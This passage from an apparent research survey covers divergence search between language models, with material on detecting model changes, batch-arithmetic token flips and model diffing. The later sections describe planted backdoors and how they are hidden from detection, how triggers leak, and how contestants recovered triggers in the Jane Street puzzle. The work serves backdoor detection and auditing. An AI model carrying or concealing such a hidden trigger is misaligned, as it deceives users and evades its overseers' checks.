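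The approximation holds only for small changes. A backdoor can change the model's logits greatly when its trigger is present, enough to change the top token even where it was far ahead.

Chauvin and colleagues attribute the exact ties they observed to rounding and to small variations between runs. They searched for ties by brute force, sending each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keeping those that gave more than one answer as border inputs. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts reveal both 75% of the time. On nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, 20,000 candidates per model yielded 105 to 1,182 border inputs, or roughly 0.5% to 6%.

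They also tested 131 live services, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 single-token prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the services. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was 76%, or 78% including services that reasoned before answering. Random guessing finds near-ties often enough that a gradient search for first-token flips should have to beat it on the same compute budget.

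To detect a change, they sampled three answers to each of five border inputs and compared them with earlier answers. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and gave an AUC of 0.9, where AUC is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. The best other method that used only output text cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much, and reached 0.88. The AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was one fine-tuning step. In 23 days of monitoring 53 live services, the method flagged lasting changes on eight, one of which matched a model swap in the provider's public changelog.

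Whether a prompt was a border input for one model was almost unrelated to whether it was one for a different model, with an odds ratio of 1.07, compared with 2.40 for the same model at different providers. The study covers only the first token of each response, so it provides no evidence about relaxed rollouts. It also measures whether a model has changed at all, and a switch between two nearly tied words can reveal even a change that no user would care about.

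### Flips that come from arithmetic

The same model can give different answers to a border input, even at temperature zero. So if two models disagree on such an input, the difference in their weights may not be the cause.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens. Many systems run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. The order can depend on how many other requests are in the same batch. *MarginGate* compares greedy responses produced in batches with a reference run whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch.

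Across five models and three benchmarks, between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps gave a different token, counting only steps before the two responses first diverged. The rate was 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. If that rate were constant, the model's output would diverge from its own reference within four tokens on 1.9% of prompts, within 15 tokens on 7% and within 200 tokens on 62%. Re-testing prompts on long greedy responses could therefore show many differences between two identical models.

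Most of these flips happened at near-ties. In 94% of the flips on Llama-3.1-8B, the reference token was one of the top two in the batched run, and it was always in the top three. At steps that flipped, an average of 2.66 tokens, including the top one, had logits within 1 of the highest, compared with 1.25 at stable steps.

Chu and colleagues used this to make greedy decoding reproducible at a lower cost. Their system recomputes a step with deterministic arithmetic only if its margin is below a threshold. They raised the threshold until every test response matched the reference, with these results on the maths problems:

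| Model | Steps that flipped | Margin threshold | Steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 4 | 18.56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 4 | 15.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 16 | 49.50% |

A small margin is a warning sign but a poor predictor of a flip. On Llama-3.1-8B, the system recomputed about 39 steps for every one that flipped, so the last column is not a rate of instability. The DeepSeek model is an exception to the near-tie pattern, since the reference token was outside the top 50 in about 10% of its flips.

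For a divergence search, the control is to run both models with batch-invariant arithmetic, so that each always gives the same response to the same prompt. If that isn't possible, as with most online services, the researcher can run model P twice under different loads and count how often its responses differ. Only differences between P's and Q's responses beyond that rate are evidence that the models differ.

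A negligible difference in the weights can decide a near-tie even when the arithmetic is deterministic, so it would help to record the margin at the first flip as well. In Chu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, batching typically moved at least one of the top 50 logits by about 0.33. The margin at the flip on prompt A is 0.04 in both models, well below that.

They also found that the deviation of the model's stored internal state from the reference stayed small until the first flip, then jumped to more than 40 times its earlier size. This makes sense for greedy decoding, since a step that picks the same token passes on exactly the same embedding. In a relaxed rollout, however, every soft token passes on the small differences in its weights. Arithmetic noise might therefore build up even where greedy decoding would suppress it, although nobody seems to have measured this.

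### High divergence and trivial differences

Large differences in probability can be trivial too. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* looked for the positions where two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite disagreed most. One version answered real users' questions, and the researchers scored each position in the answers under both versions, using the KL divergence divided by the sum of the entropies. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each version at the highest-scoring positions, at temperature 1.

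In one example, all 20 continuations from the newer version opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the older version used one. In another, the newer version always introduced a list of options with a heading, while the older version always used bold text. The researchers concluded that the method mainly revealed formatting differences and minor differences in wording.

The continuations were sampled, so this isn't a direct test of greedy decoding. But the greedy choices almost certainly differed in both examples, because a token with a probability of one half or less would come up 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. High divergence did coincide with real flips in these examples, but the flips were uninteresting.

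The two versions did format their answers differently, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. Comparing whole answers with a language model also showed that the older version was more conversational, which the KL scores did not reveal. This is probably because a difference in tone adds only a little KL at each of many words. Models put nearly all their probability on one formatting choice, so two versions that favor different choices can have a very high KL at a single position.

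A search over prompts could have the same problem if it finds questions that call for a formula or a list. Stripping the formatting from both greedy responses before scoring them would remove the most obvious cases. The Gemini experiment can't show how often a search would find such questions, because it chose positions within existing answers and gave both models the same text, rather than searching over prompts or comparing separate rollouts.

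Another experiment in the same study shows why searching over prompts is useful. A version of Google's Gemma was trained to assume that its user is a woman, and it did so when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. Comparing it with the original model on 1,000 ordinary prompts did not reveal this. Only 57 of those prompts seemed likely to elicit the assumption, and even on those the trained model made it no more often than the original.

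### Sentences chosen to make models disagree

There is good evidence that text chosen because models disagree about it reveals more than random text does. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* reports a 2022 experiment in which 100 people chose which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compares their choices with the sentences that nine language models scored higher.

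On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly ranked the same sentence higher, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. On pairs selected because two models ranked the sentences in opposite order, six of the nine models predicted people's choices significantly less well than people predicted each other's. On pairs made by replacing words, the three weakest models did worse than chance.

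In one selected pair of sentences, GPT-2 strongly preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." The model ELECTRA and all ten people who saw the pair preferred the sentence about rust.

A model prefers whichever of two sentences it scores higher, so a reversal between models is comparable to a flip. But the researchers compared the exact probabilities of real sentences throughout, so there was no relaxation gap to measure. Two models that rank sentences differently may also give the same greedy response to both. The experiment supports choosing test cases that maximise disagreement, regardless of the method used to find them.

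The results also show a weakness in penalties for unnatural text. In one run, the search changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys." GPT-2 gave the new sentence a much lower probability, while ELECTRA scored it as at least as likely as the original. People consistently preferred original sentences to altered ones, even when the strongest models scored the altered version at least as highly. A divergence search that uses a language model to keep its prompts natural would miss any unnatural text that the language model fails to penalize.

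### Searching for planted triggers

Backdoored models offer a harder test because researchers know which prompt the search should find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 of these models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included writing in a strongly negative tone and labelling unsafe messages as safe. The researchers assumed that the person looking for the trigger knows which behaviour to worry about and has the model's weights, but has no clean copy of the model.

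Three gradient-based prompt searches related to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) never recovered a planted trigger, though they found other strings that produced the unwanted behaviour. A simple look-up did much better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

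That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In one of the settings where it ranked first, 97% of the random tokens also changed the model's answer, so the ranking was meaningless. In other settings the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The look-up also had two large advantages, since the list always contained the trigger and the test inserted each token in the position the trigger had during training.

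The look-up doesn't scale to longer triggers either. Testing single tokens takes about 3.6 million prompts, and testing pairs from the same list would take 86 billion.

The failure of the gradient searches is only indirect evidence about a softmax surrogate, because they used neither a relaxed rollout nor a divergence. Rounding losses can't explain the failure, since GCG tests real prompts at every step. The searches' objective rewarded any string that produced the behaviour. A divergence search with a clean copy of the model would penalise strings that affect both models equally, which should remove some false leads. It wouldn't remove them all, because some backdoored models become easier to manipulate in general, as Hughes and colleagues found, and the clean copy would not share that weakness.

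The result raises more concern about the gradient itself. GCG's shortlist and a relaxed prompt rely on much the same gradient information. If the gradient at an ordinary prompt doesn't point towards the trigger, making the response differentiable may not help.

Some backdoors are also designed to leave little divergence for a search to use. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original on prompts without the trigger, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. The backdoor's negative tone appeared in about 68% of responses with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, which broke down. The same training mostly prevented models from learning backdoors that stop them from refusing requests, so this concealment doesn't always work.

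Other backdoors leak, meaning that text related to the trigger can also activate them. When the trigger was a set of phrases for one American president, one model also reacted to the names of two other presidents, in up to 97% of cases. Leakage makes a trigger easier to find because a search can get a signal from related words.

### A backdoor puzzle

In one public contest, people did use the divergence between two models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Contestants had to find the triggers.

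*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, describes how a two-person team worked on the warm-up model. They first found the input tokens that gave the highest KL divergence between its next-token predictions and the original Qwen model's, and used those tokens as starting points for candidate triggers. This did not work. They then amplified the difference between the two models' weights, and at one setting the model began to recite the golden ratio in words.

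They then checked this with a beam search, which builds several texts in parallel and keeps the best. Starting from almost empty prompts, the search favoured tokens with a higher log-probability under the backdoored model than under the original. After about 100 tokens, several of the top texts contained the golden ratio.

Divergence helped here, but it was used differently than in a prompt search. The beam search held the prompt fixed and varied the response, so it found what the backdoor makes the model write, not what triggers the backdoor. It also confirmed an answer the team already suspected. The search used no gradients or soft tokens.

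Once GCG had the golden ratio as a fixed target text, it soon found prompts that produced that text, several of which contained words like "pi" and "digit". According to the organisers' solution, relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the backdoor often fired on other mentions of pi.

Even with a target, prompts with a low average loss often failed to produce the text under greedy decoding when the team used targets of about 100 tokens on the larger models. This happened because the loss was computed with teacher forcing, which scores each token as if the model had already produced all the earlier target tokens. If a prompt gives the first target token a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 99 a probability of 0.999, the average loss is only 0.047, but greedy decoding will almost certainly start with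 a different token. Shortening the target to 10 or 20 tokens helped.

The official trigger may itself be a case where the models really diverge but their greedy outputs don't differ. One contestant, replying to ricsonc in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a help thread for the contest, tried six lengths of the digits of pi with two system prompts. Greedy decoding never produced the golden ratio, while sampling at temperature 0.7 produced it in 8 of about 1,200 responses. If this informal test is right, re-testing with greedy decoding alone would have rejected the prompt that the backdoor's designers intended.

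On the three large models, the same beam search found academic and encyclopaedic text in Hebrew, Korean and German. The organisers later listed German text from the third model as a false positive. The team proposed a trigger for each model and ran sensible controls, including a check that GCG could not find reliable triggers for the same outputs on the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls could show that an odd behaviour was specific to one model, but not that anyone had planted it. The proposed trigger for the first model was wrong; the real one was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next board. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

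*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how its author, a contestant, solved the first model by comparing its weights with those of the original model. The differences pointed to tokens containing "O" and ".", the symbols for live and dead cells, and another language model helped guess the rest. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a more systematic version of this idea on a 360-million-parameter model. An automatic rule that never saw the trigger picked the correct word in all 12 tests, although two answers differed in capitalisation. Words recovered from the weights could serve as starting prompts for a divergence search. This would help most when the two models behave almost identically on everything except the trigger.
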